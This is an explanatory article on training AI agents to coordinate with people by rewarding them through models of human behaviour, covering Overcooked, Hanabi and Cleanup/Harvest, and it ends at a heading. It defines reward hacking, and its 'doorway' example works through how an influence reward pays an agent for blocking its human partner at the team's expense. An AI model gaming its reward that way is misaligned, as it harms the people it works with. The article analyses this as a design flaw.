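# Using models of human behaviour to reward AI agents for coordinating with people

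## What it means to reward an agent using a model of its partner

Human-AI coordination is the study of how to build agents that share a task with a person when neither controls the other. Examples include a household robot that clears the table while its owner cooks, and a computer-controlled player on a team with human players in a video game. One way to train such an agent starts with a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do in a given situation. The designer uses the model's output to compute extra reward for the agent, for example for doing a job that the person will probably leave undone.

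The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. The agent repeatedly observes its environment and picks an action, and a reward function scores each action with a number. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Roughly, it makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than usual, and less probable otherwise. Most versions also discount later rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, 20 points that arrive 100 steps from now count for about 7.

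The environment determines which actions are possible and what follows from them, but a designer has to write the reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this matters because a badly written reward can lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns reward through behaviour the designer never intended.

Task reward, which much of the literature calls extrinsic reward, is the score the environment gives for doing the job. Intrinsic reward is a score the designer computes with a separate formula. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), designers usually add intrinsic reward to the task reward as a bonus or use it instead. The paper cautions that psychologists use the term differently. In a training program, an intrinsic reward is only a number and doesn't imply that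 the agent feels motivated.

In the additive version, the total reward at each step is

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward,

where η (eta) is a weight that can shrink as training goes on. This is the form in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also gives the reason for shrinking it: a bonus that never fades can bias the finished policy away from the one that does the job best. Yu and colleagues write the sum with weights λ and 1 − λ instead. Apart from overall scale the two forms agree, and setting λ to 1 covers the case where intrinsic reward stands alone.

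Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that its own predictor gets wrong. Empowerment rewards encourage it to be where its actions have the most control over what happens next. Neither formula needs a partner. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) includes other agents in the formula. In one of its experiments, each agent had a network trained to predict the actions of the other artificial agents, and earned extra reward when its own action changed those predictions. If a model of human behaviour replaced that network, the reward would depend on a prediction about people.

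### Overcooked and the two-job kitchen

Here, a coordination task is one in which all players receive the same reward and the best action for each depends on what the others do. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small game trees to show why a wrong guess about the other player does more harm in a coordination task than in a competitive one. In the competitive tree, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the shared-reward tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree.

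To study the problem, they built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, transfer it to a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook can step in four directions, wait, or "interact" with the tile in front, which performs an action such as taking an onion, dropping it in a pot or picking up a plate. Onions and plates never run out, so the only limit is time, which was 400 timesteps per game in the original experiments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use the game to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, and the five original layouts are still the usual test.

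In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) quantify how much the layouts differ in what they demand of a team. For each layout, they trained ten agents independently, each with copies of itself as partners (self-play), and then paired the ten with one another. They repeated the experiment, still training each agent only with itself but starting its practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

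| Layout | What it demands | Score with own copy | Score with a different agent | Score with a different agent, after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the job that one's own side of the kitchen makes quick | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a central obstacle without blocking the other cook | 214 | 96 | 198 |
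| Forced Coordination | Handing items over, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, agents do well with almost any competent partner. In the other three, scores fall sharply when the partner changes, and more varied training recovers much of the loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from agents reaching situations they had never seen, more than from clashing conventions, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination with unfamiliar partners. The Coordination Ring result fits this conclusion less well, because agents' scores with copies of themselves also rose (to 269) and a gap of 71 points remained. Still, the finding is a reason to treat any Overcooked result with care, since a bonus that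 merely pushes an agent into more varied situations could raise its score without teaching it anything about people.

The 20 points for serving a soup are also hard to learn from, because an untrained agent acting more or less at random will hardly ever complete the long chain of actions needed to earn them. Carroll and colleagues therefore added small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced them to zero over the course of training. More recently, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) lists a reward of 3 points for onion-handling steps alongside the usual 20 per soup. These intermediate rewards guide the agent through the recipe without any prediction about its partner, and researchers usually count them as part of the task reward.

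An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how predicting a partner's actions could help an agent in the game. A finished soup needs a plate, and a second pot needs another onion. Because of the layout, it is more efficient for the human to add the onion and the agent to plate the soup. But the human is standing near the plates and is probably about to take one. An agent trained to expect an ideal partner keeps walking towards its own plate dispenser, so both players get plates and neither brings the onion.

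Stripped down, that moment becomes a game small enough to work out by hand, the two-job kitchen. Each round the human and the agent each fetch either onions or a plate. The team scores 1 if the jobs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the human fetches onions with probability *q*. Then:

- fetching the plate earns the agent's team *q* on average;
- fetching onions earns 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, the plate earns 0.7 and onions earn 0.3. To choose the better job, the agent only needs to know whether *q* is above or below one half. The gain from choosing correctly grows as *q* moves away from one half, from 0.02 a round at *q* = 0.51 to 0.98 at *q* = 0.99.

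People's habits also vary with the situation. Say the human starts half the rounds near the onions and fetches onions with probability 0.9 in those rounds, but 0.1 in the others. Over all rounds *q* averages 0.5, so an agent that ignores where the human is standing earns at most 0.5 a round on average, while an agent that takes it into account earns 0.9.

### Three uses of a human model

A designer can use a human model in three places, which are easy to confuse because all of them produce an agent that "uses a model of people".

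The model can serve as a **practice partner**, playing the human's part in simulation while the agent learns. Carroll and colleagues did this by treating the model's choices as part of the environment, which turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem. They wanted an alternative to self-play because agents trained that way often do badly with people. In the two-job kitchen, the agent would play many rounds with a simulated human who fetches onions 70% of the time. Without being told the 70% figure, it would learn by trial that fetching plates earns more reward. With enough practice, it learns the best response, meaning the policy that earns the most task reward with that fixed partner.

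**A prediction about the partner can be an input to the policy**, so that it changes what the agent does during play. In the kitchen, the agent would receive the current *q* each round and fetch the plate whenever *q* is above one half. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did something similar in Overcooked with simulated partners. They sorted a pool of practice partners into clusters by how well they played together and trained a specialist policy for each cluster. During a game, a network estimates the current partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the estimate determines which specialist acts. Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect without a separate partner model, by training the agent's own network to predict the next state of the game. In one Coordination Ring situation, their agent puts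 its onion in the nearest pot when its partner is skilled, but with a weak partner it tends to use the other pot, where the onion completes a soup.

**As the source of a reward.** The model's output is part of the formula that calculates the agent's reward during training. For example, a designer could give a kitchen agent a bonus equal to the model's probability that the human is taking the other job. If the model's probability that the human is fetching onions is *q* = 0.7, the agent gets a bonus of 0.7 for fetching the plate and 0.3 for fetching onions. The task reward in this game is 1 or 0 depending on what the human did that round, whereas the bonus for each job is the same every time, so it is a steadier signal to learn from. However, the agent gets the bonus even if the model is wrong about people. After training, the designer can discard both the model and the formula, because only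 the policy has to run.

Designers often combine rewards based on a human model with simulated practice. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, do both in Overcooked with models fitted to recorded human play. The human model acts as the agent's partner, and its moves are also used to compute an intrinsic reward. At each step, the training program constructs a counterfactual situation in which the human model made the same move but the agent did nothing. It then compares the probability that the agent's policy gives its action in the actual and counterfactual situations, and gives a larger bonus for a larger difference. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of this bonus, a second bonus for its own less probable actions, and the task reward. Hao and colleagues count only soups when they report the agent's performance, which is sensible because an agent could accumulate intrinsic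 reward without being useful.

If practising with a human model already leads the agent to the best response, it may not need a bonus. In the two-job kitchen, the bonus doesn't change the final choice, because the plate is the right choice at *q* = 0.7 with or without it. The case for a bonus rests on longer tasks, where extra reward at every step may guide the agent to good joint behaviour that it would otherwise find late or miss. One can test this by comparing the agent with one trained alongside the same human model on task reward alone.

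### KL divergence and mutual information

Many of the reward formulas measure how much a prediction changes, mostly using two quantities from information theory that are both measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely outcomes has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among ten has about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. Take the human who fetches onions half the time overall but nine times in ten when standing near them. To compare the second prediction with the first, take each job in turn, find the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weight it by the job's probability in the second prediction, and add up:

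0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Swapping the two predictions gives a KL divergence of about 0.74. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order, so a designer has to decide which prediction goes first.

Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Without knowing where the human stands, the agent has one bit of uncertainty about which job the human will take. Knowing the position reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so position and job share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. This matches the KL figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the prediction made knowing the position and the one made without it, and in this example the divergence is about 0.53 bits wherever the human stands.

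Jaques and colleagues rely on that link, with the agent's own action in place of the human's position. The reward is the KL divergence between two predictions of the partner's next action: one given what the agent did, and one averaged over the actions it might have taken. Averaged over many steps, this reward estimates the mutual information between the two players' actions. Neither quantity includes the team's score. A human with the opposite habit, who fetched plates when standing near the onions and onions otherwise, would produce the same 0.53 bits, and so could a habit that made the team fail every round. Any connection between this reward and serving soup has to come from the task reward used alongside it or from the rest of the design.

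A developer first records people doing the task and fits a human model to the recordings. The developer then decides what the added reward should encourage and how much to weight it relative to the task reward as training proceeds. The finished agent plays first with human models fitted to data from other people, and then with people.

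## Building the human model and the baseline the reward must beat

An added reward is worth having only if an agent trained with it outperforms the baseline, which is an agent trained with the same human model on task reward alone.

### Recording people and cloning their play

Carroll and colleagues made the recordings that much of the later Overcooked research relies on. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and recorded pairs playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. They dropped games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example), which left 12 to 17 games per layout. Because of this filter, the human models describe fairly competent players, and an agent trained with them gets little practice with beginners.

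Next, they randomly divided each layout's games into two groups and split every game into two single-player records, which gave about 36,000 timesteps per layout in total. They fitted one human model to the first group for agents to practise with, and a held-out model to the second group to stand in for a new person at test time. Without this division, an agent could score well by fitting the quirks of the model it had practised with. If one person's games were in both groups, that person's habits would shape both models, so ideally each person's games are all in the same group.

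Behaviour cloning turns the records into a model by supervised learning. For each recorded timestep, the network receives a description of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training raises the probability *p* of the action the person took by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p* over the recorded timesteps.

In the two-job kitchen, one could clone people by counting. If players who start near the onions fetch onions in 90 of 100 recorded rounds, the cloned model does so with probability 0.9. The full game has too many situations for counting, so the network has to predict what people would do in situations that nobody recorded. To make this easier, Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the player's position relative to the nearest onion. The models still got stuck at times, for instance by walking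 into each other repeatedly, so they were made to take a random action after three timesteps in the same place.

Most pairs made of two copies of the same cloned model did about as well as average people in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

A single cloned model also blends the habits of different players. Suppose half the recorded players always walk clockwise round a ring and half always walk anticlockwise. A network that doesn't receive the player's identity or past moves may give each direction a probability of one half at every step, and so may keep switching direction, which no recorded player did. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, checked how much of human play the 2019 models reproduce. For each game, they computed the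 share of the onions a player put in the pots and the share of the soups the player delivered. The recorded people varied widely on both measures, while the cloned models covered only a narrow part of that range.

### The best response against self-play in 2019

To train a best response, Carroll and colleagues paired an agent with the practice human model and trained it using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On most layouts this failed at first. The human model was already earning points, so the agent relied on it and never learned to cook. They solved the problem by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy with the human model. In Cramped Room, the replacement began at 500,000 timesteps and finished at 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this gradual replacement because neither player can score there alone.

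They compared this best-response agent with an agent trained by self-play, the cloned model itself used as an agent, and an agent from population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best periodically replaced the worst. To estimate the highest score they could expect from any agent, they also trained one directly with the held-out model.

Each agent then played with the held-out human model. The self-play and population-trained agents, which scored very well when paired with themselves, struggled even to match the cloned model's score. The best-response agent scored higher than both and came closer to the score of the agent trained with the held-out model. The remaining gap came from differences between the two human models.

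Gameplay recordings suggest why self-play agents failed. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot. A human would start filling the bottom one while the agent waited for someone to collect the soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually had a fixed direction of travel for each part of the task, and if the human came the other way, it kept colliding with them until they moved aside. The best-response agent used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the human's route. It learned to adapt without a separate reward for doing so, because blocking the human model meant fewer soups.

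On two layouts, they also tested planners, programs that search ahead for the best sequence of moves. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every move. It did badly with the held-out model, largely because it planned for a partner who wastes no steps. A planner given the exact held-out model did much better. But a planner that used the practice model often got stuck in loops with the held-out one, earning little or nothing for the rest of the game. All the players in that experiment always took their most probable action, so no randomness could break the loop. The mismatch between the two human models caused these failures even though both models came from the same pool of recordings.

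Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of three agents. The best-response agent scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents on three layouts and roughly equalled the better of them on the other two. Over all layouts, its advantage was significant against both (*p* = 0.01 against self-play). This excludes 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The weaker result matters too, because people who obstruct an agent on purpose are still users.

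The difference was smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, even when someone was standing in it. Real players learned to move out of the way, which the cloned model couldn't do. So tests with a cloned model can exaggerate how badly a rigid agent does with people. Training with a cloned model has a related drawback, because the agent never has a partner who learns.

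Another possible explanation for the result is that a cloned model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent saw more situations. That could have helped whether or not the model resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training and planning should also have helped with unfamiliar situations, yet both did badly. But they allowed that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

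Later work has made that explanation more plausible. Gessler and colleagues recovered much of the score that self-play agents lose when paired with one another, just by varying the starting situations. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent without any human data, using varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored higher with 73 human participants than five competing agents, though none of those was a best response to a cloned human. Plain self-play agents often fail even with one another, so beating that baseline shows little about whether a human model, or a reward computed from one, is any good.

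### Inventing partners with hidden preferences

One alternative to recording people is to invent partners who want different things. Yu and colleagues give each simulated partner a hidden reward of its own, which the agent can't see:

hidden reward = *w*₁ × event₁ + *w*₂ × event₂ + …

Each event is something that can happen in the kitchen, and the weight *w* says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. For the three onion-only layouts in their experiments, they drew the weights at random from these values:

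| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Taking a plate from the dispenser | 0 or 10 |
| Picking up a finished soup | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Serving a soup | −10 or 0 |
| The task reward itself | 0 or 1 |

A partner that gets +10 for putting onions in pots and −10 for serving should keep the pots full and leave the serving to someone else. The table allows 216 combinations. For each layout, the researchers trained 36 partners and kept the 18 that differed most in how often each event occurred. They then added 18 partners trained on the ordinary game score and trained the final agent with the resulting 36. The agent's network had memory, so it could adjust to its partner during a game.

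The hidden rewards belong only to the partners. They shape who the agent practises with and are not an intrinsic reward for the agent.

The method's advantage is clearest in Distant Tomato, a layout designed by Yu and colleagues where onion and tomato soups both earn 20 points, but tomatoes are further away and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Partners trained on the game score all learn to make onion soup. An agent that has practised only with them will drop onions into a pot that a human who prefers tomato soup has begun to fill. The new agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while three agents trained without hidden preferences averaged between 16 and 23.

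Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, twelve on each of five layouts. On the Distant Tomato layout, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, while the other three agents never did. On Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, the new agent averaged 383 points with people, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. On Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four agents scored about the same.

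An added reward can't teach an agent what to do in a situation that its practice partners never create. In Distant Tomato, the agents earned 10 extra points for picking up a tomato when the partner wasn't holding one and a part-filled pot contained only tomatoes. This in effect rewarded them for helping with the partner's soup, and the reward stayed at half strength or more throughout training. Agents trained without tomato-loving partners had the same reward but never helped with a tomato soup, probably because their partners hardly ever started one, so they had almost no chance to earn it. The agents also lost 15 points for starting one themselves.

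Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would make it a sensible choice. The proof covers only players who don't adapt, and it allows any reward function. A reward built from a short list of events can represent far fewer preferences. For instance, no event in the table corresponds to a preference for walking clockwise. Designers need to know the task to choose the list, and if they leave out something people care about, the partners' rewards won't reflect it.

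### Sampling partner styles from a generative model

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with the blending problem by giving the human model an extra input for style. The method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which is two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a style code of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from the code and the game so far. If one player goes clockwise and another anticlockwise, they can have different codes, so the decoder doesn't have to average their actions.

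Training minimises

prediction loss + β × KL(codes for this game ‖ standard bell curve).

The second term keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a code drawn at random from that distribution should produce a plausible player. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a new code and the agent plays with the resulting partner.

The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. In the version that did best, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on simulated games and then fine-tuned it on a small set of human games. They also ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the codes and drew new partners from around that average. This way, a little human data shifts practice towards the human-like styles among the many the model can produce.

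Eighty people recruited online played with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with both onions and tomatoes. These are the average scores for five of the agents:

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| One cloned human model | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | 60 | 78 |
| Varied simulated agents | 76 | 64 |
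| Generative model of those simulated agents | 81 | 88 |
| The same, adjusted and steered with human games | 91 | 93 |

The steered version has the highest average on both layouts. In Counter Circuit, its lead over the 2019 recipe, which trains an agent with one cloned human, is large and statistically clear. In Multi-strategy Counter, the more complicated layout, its lead of 93 to 85 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.426), so the 2019 recipe did about as well there as anything in the study. The 2019 recipe also beat the varied simulated agents by 21 points on that layout, though it lost to them by 22 in Counter Circuit. A new reward therefore needs to be compared with both the cloned-human and the varied-agent baselines.

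The generative model can't produce strategies that are missing from its recordings. One of the simulated populations never learned to use tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter. The agent trained with a generative model of that population scored only 35 with people.

### Refining a cloned model without losing the human style

Reinforcement learning can make a cloned model more competent, but on its own it tends to replace human habits with whatever scores best. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses a KL penalty to limit this drift in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. The top score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero.

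They cloned human play from over 147,000 online games, then continued training by self-play to minimise

(1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL(cloned model ‖ refined model).

The first term falls as the model learns to win more points, and the second rises as the model's action probabilities move away from the cloned model's. Raising the weight λ from 0 to 1 shifts the training objective from only winning points to only matching the cloned model of human play.

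To see the size of the penalty, suppose the cloned human in the two-job kitchen fetches onions with probability 0.9 when standing near them. A refined model that lowers this to 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 0.53 bits from the clone, and one that lowers it to 0.1 has about 2.5 bits, so reversing a human habit is penalised much more than a smaller departure. The penalty grows without limit as the refined model's probability for something people do approaches zero, so the refined model can't easily drop a human move altogether.

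This approach suits a task where people follow shared conventions and a cloned model makes ruinous mistakes. However, the refinement pushes the model towards higher scores, so it may remove real human errors along with the errors the model makes in imitating people. An agent that must cope with people's mistakes would then get too little practice with them. Dizdarević and colleagues found that the refined models gave hints about as often as people do, but did not test the models in games with people. They use the models as standard test partners in a public challenge.

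### Why predicting the next action is a weak check

Measuring how often a human model predicts a person's next action in recordings it hasn't seen can be a misleading test, as the Hanabi models show. In one two-player case, the cloned model predicted 66% of human moves correctly and the refined model 63%, but when each played with a copy of itself, the cloned model scored zero in 11% of games and the refined model in 0.1%. In one three-player case, the cloned model again predicted better, 51% to 43%, but scored zero in 76% of games. By contrast, Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 of the human games, and none of them scored below 13.

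Small errors compound once a model plays a game itself. Its own last move determines the next situation, whereas every question in a prediction test starts from a situation that a real person reached. One odd move can lead to a situation that nobody recorded, where the model's predictions are worse and another odd move is more likely.

As a rough illustration, suppose a cloned model makes a humanlike move 99.9% of the time but never recovers after its first bad one. In a 400-timestep game, it has a 33% chance of making a bad move, and it spends an average of about 70 timesteps not acting like a human. With 99% accuracy, that average rises to about 300 timesteps, even though the two models differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a prediction test. Real models do sometimes recover, and the random-action rule in the 2019 models was there to help them do so.

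Accuracy also weights every timestep equally. Most timesteps in Overcooked are routine walking, and players choose between jobs less often. If one timestep in twenty involves such a choice, a model that predicts the walking perfectly and guesses the choices by coin toss is still 97.5% accurate, but it would be useless for deciding which job to leave to the human. Low accuracy, however, can be unavoidable. If a person fetches onions 70% of the time at random, even a perfect model can't predict more than 70% of those choices on average.

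A more informative check is to have the model play whole games and compare them with human games. Useful comparisons include the score, how often the model gets stuck, and the shares of cooking and delivering that Yu and colleagues measured. It also helps to report accuracy separately for the moments when a player commits to a job.

### When an added reward can help

If *J*(π, *h*) is the expected task reward when policy π plays with human model *h*, then by the definition of a best response, for every π,

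*J*(π, *h*) ≤ *J*(best response to *h*, *h*).

The policy π can come from any kind of training, including training with an intrinsic reward. So if the human model is accurate, the task reward captures what the person wants, and training explores enough to find the best response, the agent will anticipate its partner and take on the leftover jobs whenever that earns more, without a bonus for either. An added reward can then only affect which of several equally good policies the agent learns, or lead it to a worse one. In the two-job kitchen with *q* = 0.7, a bonus of more than 0.4 for fetching onions would make the agent fetch onions and lower the team's score by 0.4 points a round.

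The same holds for learning about an unfamiliar partner. Suppose half of all partners always fetch onions and the other half always fetch plates. An agent without memory averages 5 points over ten rounds. An agent with memory can see which job its partner does in the first round and do the other one from then on, which averages 9.5. The second policy already earns more ordinary task reward, so in principle the agent doesn't need a separate reward for identifying its partner.

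An added reward can therefore help only where one of the three assumptions fails. Training often fails to find the best response, as it did when Carroll and colleagues' agents left all the cooking to the human model. A bonus for useful joint behaviour might have got those agents to help, but a period of self-play did get them to help, so a fair comparison would give the baseline agent self-play too. If the reward only speeds up learning, the gap between the two agents should shrink as they train for longer, and comparing them at several points in training would help test this.

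The baseline also needs careful tuning. Before Yu and colleagues' comparison, the best published score with the 2019 human models from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages was 141. They retrained an existing method with a larger set of partners, a network with memory and other changes, and it scored 292. Their new method scored 300. The fair comparison gives the new method a gain of about 8 points, but it would have appeared to add 159 against the published score.

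The second assumption fails when the designer doesn't know the person's goal. A household robot, for example, has no score for what its owner wants that afternoon. Even in Distant Tomato, the task reward gives 20 points for any soup, although one player wants to make tomato soup. An intrinsic reward could stand in for the missing goal, perhaps by encouraging the agent to keep the person's options open. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the task reward as written. Since that reward omits the person's goal, a test of whether the bonus worked has to use goals hidden from the agent or people's own judgements of whether the agent helped.

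Finally, real people may behave in ways that the human model never does. A best response to the model can depend on its peculiarities, and a bonus might steer the agent towards behaviour that works with more partners, even if it scores lower with the original one. To show that it does, a developer has to test both agents with partners that neither practised with. The developer also has to compare the bonus with the simpler remedy of more varied practice. In a foraging game where two players must meet at the same goal, Zhang and colleagues compared an agent trained by self-play on many maps with one that also had varied partners. With new partners on new maps, the agent trained without varied partners scored about half as much as the other.

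Zhang and colleagues' agent scored higher with people than other agents, including PACE, which earns an added reward for identifying its partner. But their agent also trained on many more kitchens than PACE did, so the result doesn't show that the reward was useless. Showing that would require comparing two agents with the same kitchens, partners, network and training time, only one of which receives the reward.

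## Rewards for influencing, steadying or responding to the partner

When two people cook together, what each one does depends on what the other does. Some researchers have rewarded agents for that dependence itself, hoping that useful coordination would follow. Jaques and colleagues reward an agent when its actions change its partner's. They point out that two agents handling one object together must strongly affect each other's movements. However, agents can also strongly affect each other without getting anything done.

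### How the influence reward works

At each timestep, the training program does the following:

1. After the agent acts, the program computes the partner's action probabilities given that action.
2. It replaces the agent's action with others the agent could have taken. For each of these counterfactual actions, it computes the partner's probabilities again, keeping everything else the partner has seen and remembered the same.
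3. It averages the results, weighting each action by the probability that the agent's own policy gave it. The average describes what the partner would do if it took no account of the agent's action.
4. It pays the agent the KL divergence between the partner's actual probabilities and the averaged ones. If there are several partners, it adds up the divergences.

Writing *a* for the agent's action, *b* for the partner's and π for the agent's policy, the reward for action *a* is

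influence(*a*) = Σ_b p(*b* | *a*) × log [p(*b* | *a*) / p(*b*)],

where p(*b*) is the average from step 3. If the partner would have acted the same way whatever the agent did, the reward is zero.

To see why this reward averages out to the mutual information between the two players' actions, start from the formula for mutual information:

Σ_a,b p(*a*, *b*) × log [p(*a*, *b*) / (π(*a*) × p(*b*))].

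Since p(*a*, *b*) = π(*a*) × p(*b* | *a*), the π(*a*) inside the logarithm cancels, leaving Σ_a π(*a*) × influence(*a*). Jaques and colleagues reward the agent for the specific action it takes because this makes it easier for the agent to learn which of its actions had the effect.

### Cleanup and Harvest

They tested the reward in two games with five agents. Unlike in Overcooked, each agent earns its own task reward, 1 point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy picking can permanently destroy a patch. In both games, an agent does best in the short run by letting others clean or limit their picking.

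In the first experiment, the program read the partners' probabilities directly from their networks. In the third experiment, each agent estimated them with its own prediction network, using everyone's last actions and its own view of the game. Because the predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight, an agent could earn influence reward only from those it could see. The table shows the five agents' total reward at the end of training in each experiment, including the second, which used messages.

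| Added reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal earnings (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the partners' own networks | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat the agents with no added reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. Unlike the influence reward, the earlier method needs agents to see one another's earnings. The learned-model version, which is the closest to a reward computed from a human model, did best in Cleanup but was the weakest of the three in Harvest.

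Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the same extra prediction network but earned no reward from it. These agents did better than agents without the network, which shows that learning to predict others helps on its own. The agents with the influence reward did better still.

In Cleanup, the influence reward unexpectedly led one agent to share useful information through its movements. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about. A nearby agent that couldn't see the apple could infer from this movement that there was one and change its plans. An agent that had been cleaning the river could also tell that no apples had grown yet if the influencing agent was standing still.

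It is unclear how much of this carries over to Overcooked, because neither cook there gains by leaving the work to the other. Other added rewards have also solved the Cleanup problem. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists influence alongside a reward for keeping a set ratio between an agent's own earnings and everyone else's. Success in Cleanup therefore doesn't show that influence is specially connected with cooperation.

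Using the reward with people also requires a human model that can predict responses to actions the agent didn't take. If no recorded player stood in a doorway on purpose, the model has to extrapolate how people would respond.

### Standing in the doorway

Suppose that in the two-job kitchen the human sees what the agent is doing before choosing a job. The agent now has a third option, which is to stand in the doorway and block the way to both the onions and the plates. The human can also wait. A human model gives these probabilities:

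| Agent's action | Human fetches onions | Human fetches a plate | Human waits | Team's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a plate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fetches onions | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Stands in the doorway | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

With equal weights on the agent's three actions, the averaged prediction is about 0.317 for onions, 0.317 for a plate and 0.367 for waiting. Natural logarithms give the KL divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Blocking earns

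2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.317) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.367) ≈ 0.62 nats.

The same calculation gives about 0.24 nats each for fetching a plate and fetching onions. Blocking earns more than twice as much influence reward as either useful job, even though the team never scores when the agent blocks.

The actual formula weights the alternatives by the agent's own policy. If the agent always blocks, the actual and averaged predictions are identical and the reward is zero. But blocking occasionally brings a large reward. An agent that only fetches, choosing onions half the time and plates the other half, gets about 0.05 nats a round, compared with about 1.76 the first time it blocks. If influence is the only reward, training should settle where all three actions get the same reward, about 0.39 nats. The agent then blocks in 48% of rounds, and the team's average score falls from 0.6 to 0.31. Adding the task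 reward makes the agent fetch more often, by an amount that depends on how the two rewards are weighted.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that whether the reward produces cooperation may depend on the task and on the balance with task reward. In one of their tests, an agent could either collect apples or open a box with another agent inside. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of games, while agents without it never did. Both letting a partner out and getting in its way change what it does next, so the reward could encourage either.

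*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly says that the reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets. In the paper's own method, each agent maximises control over future states, and the designer can choose whether that control is the agent's own or someone else's.

### Influence through messages

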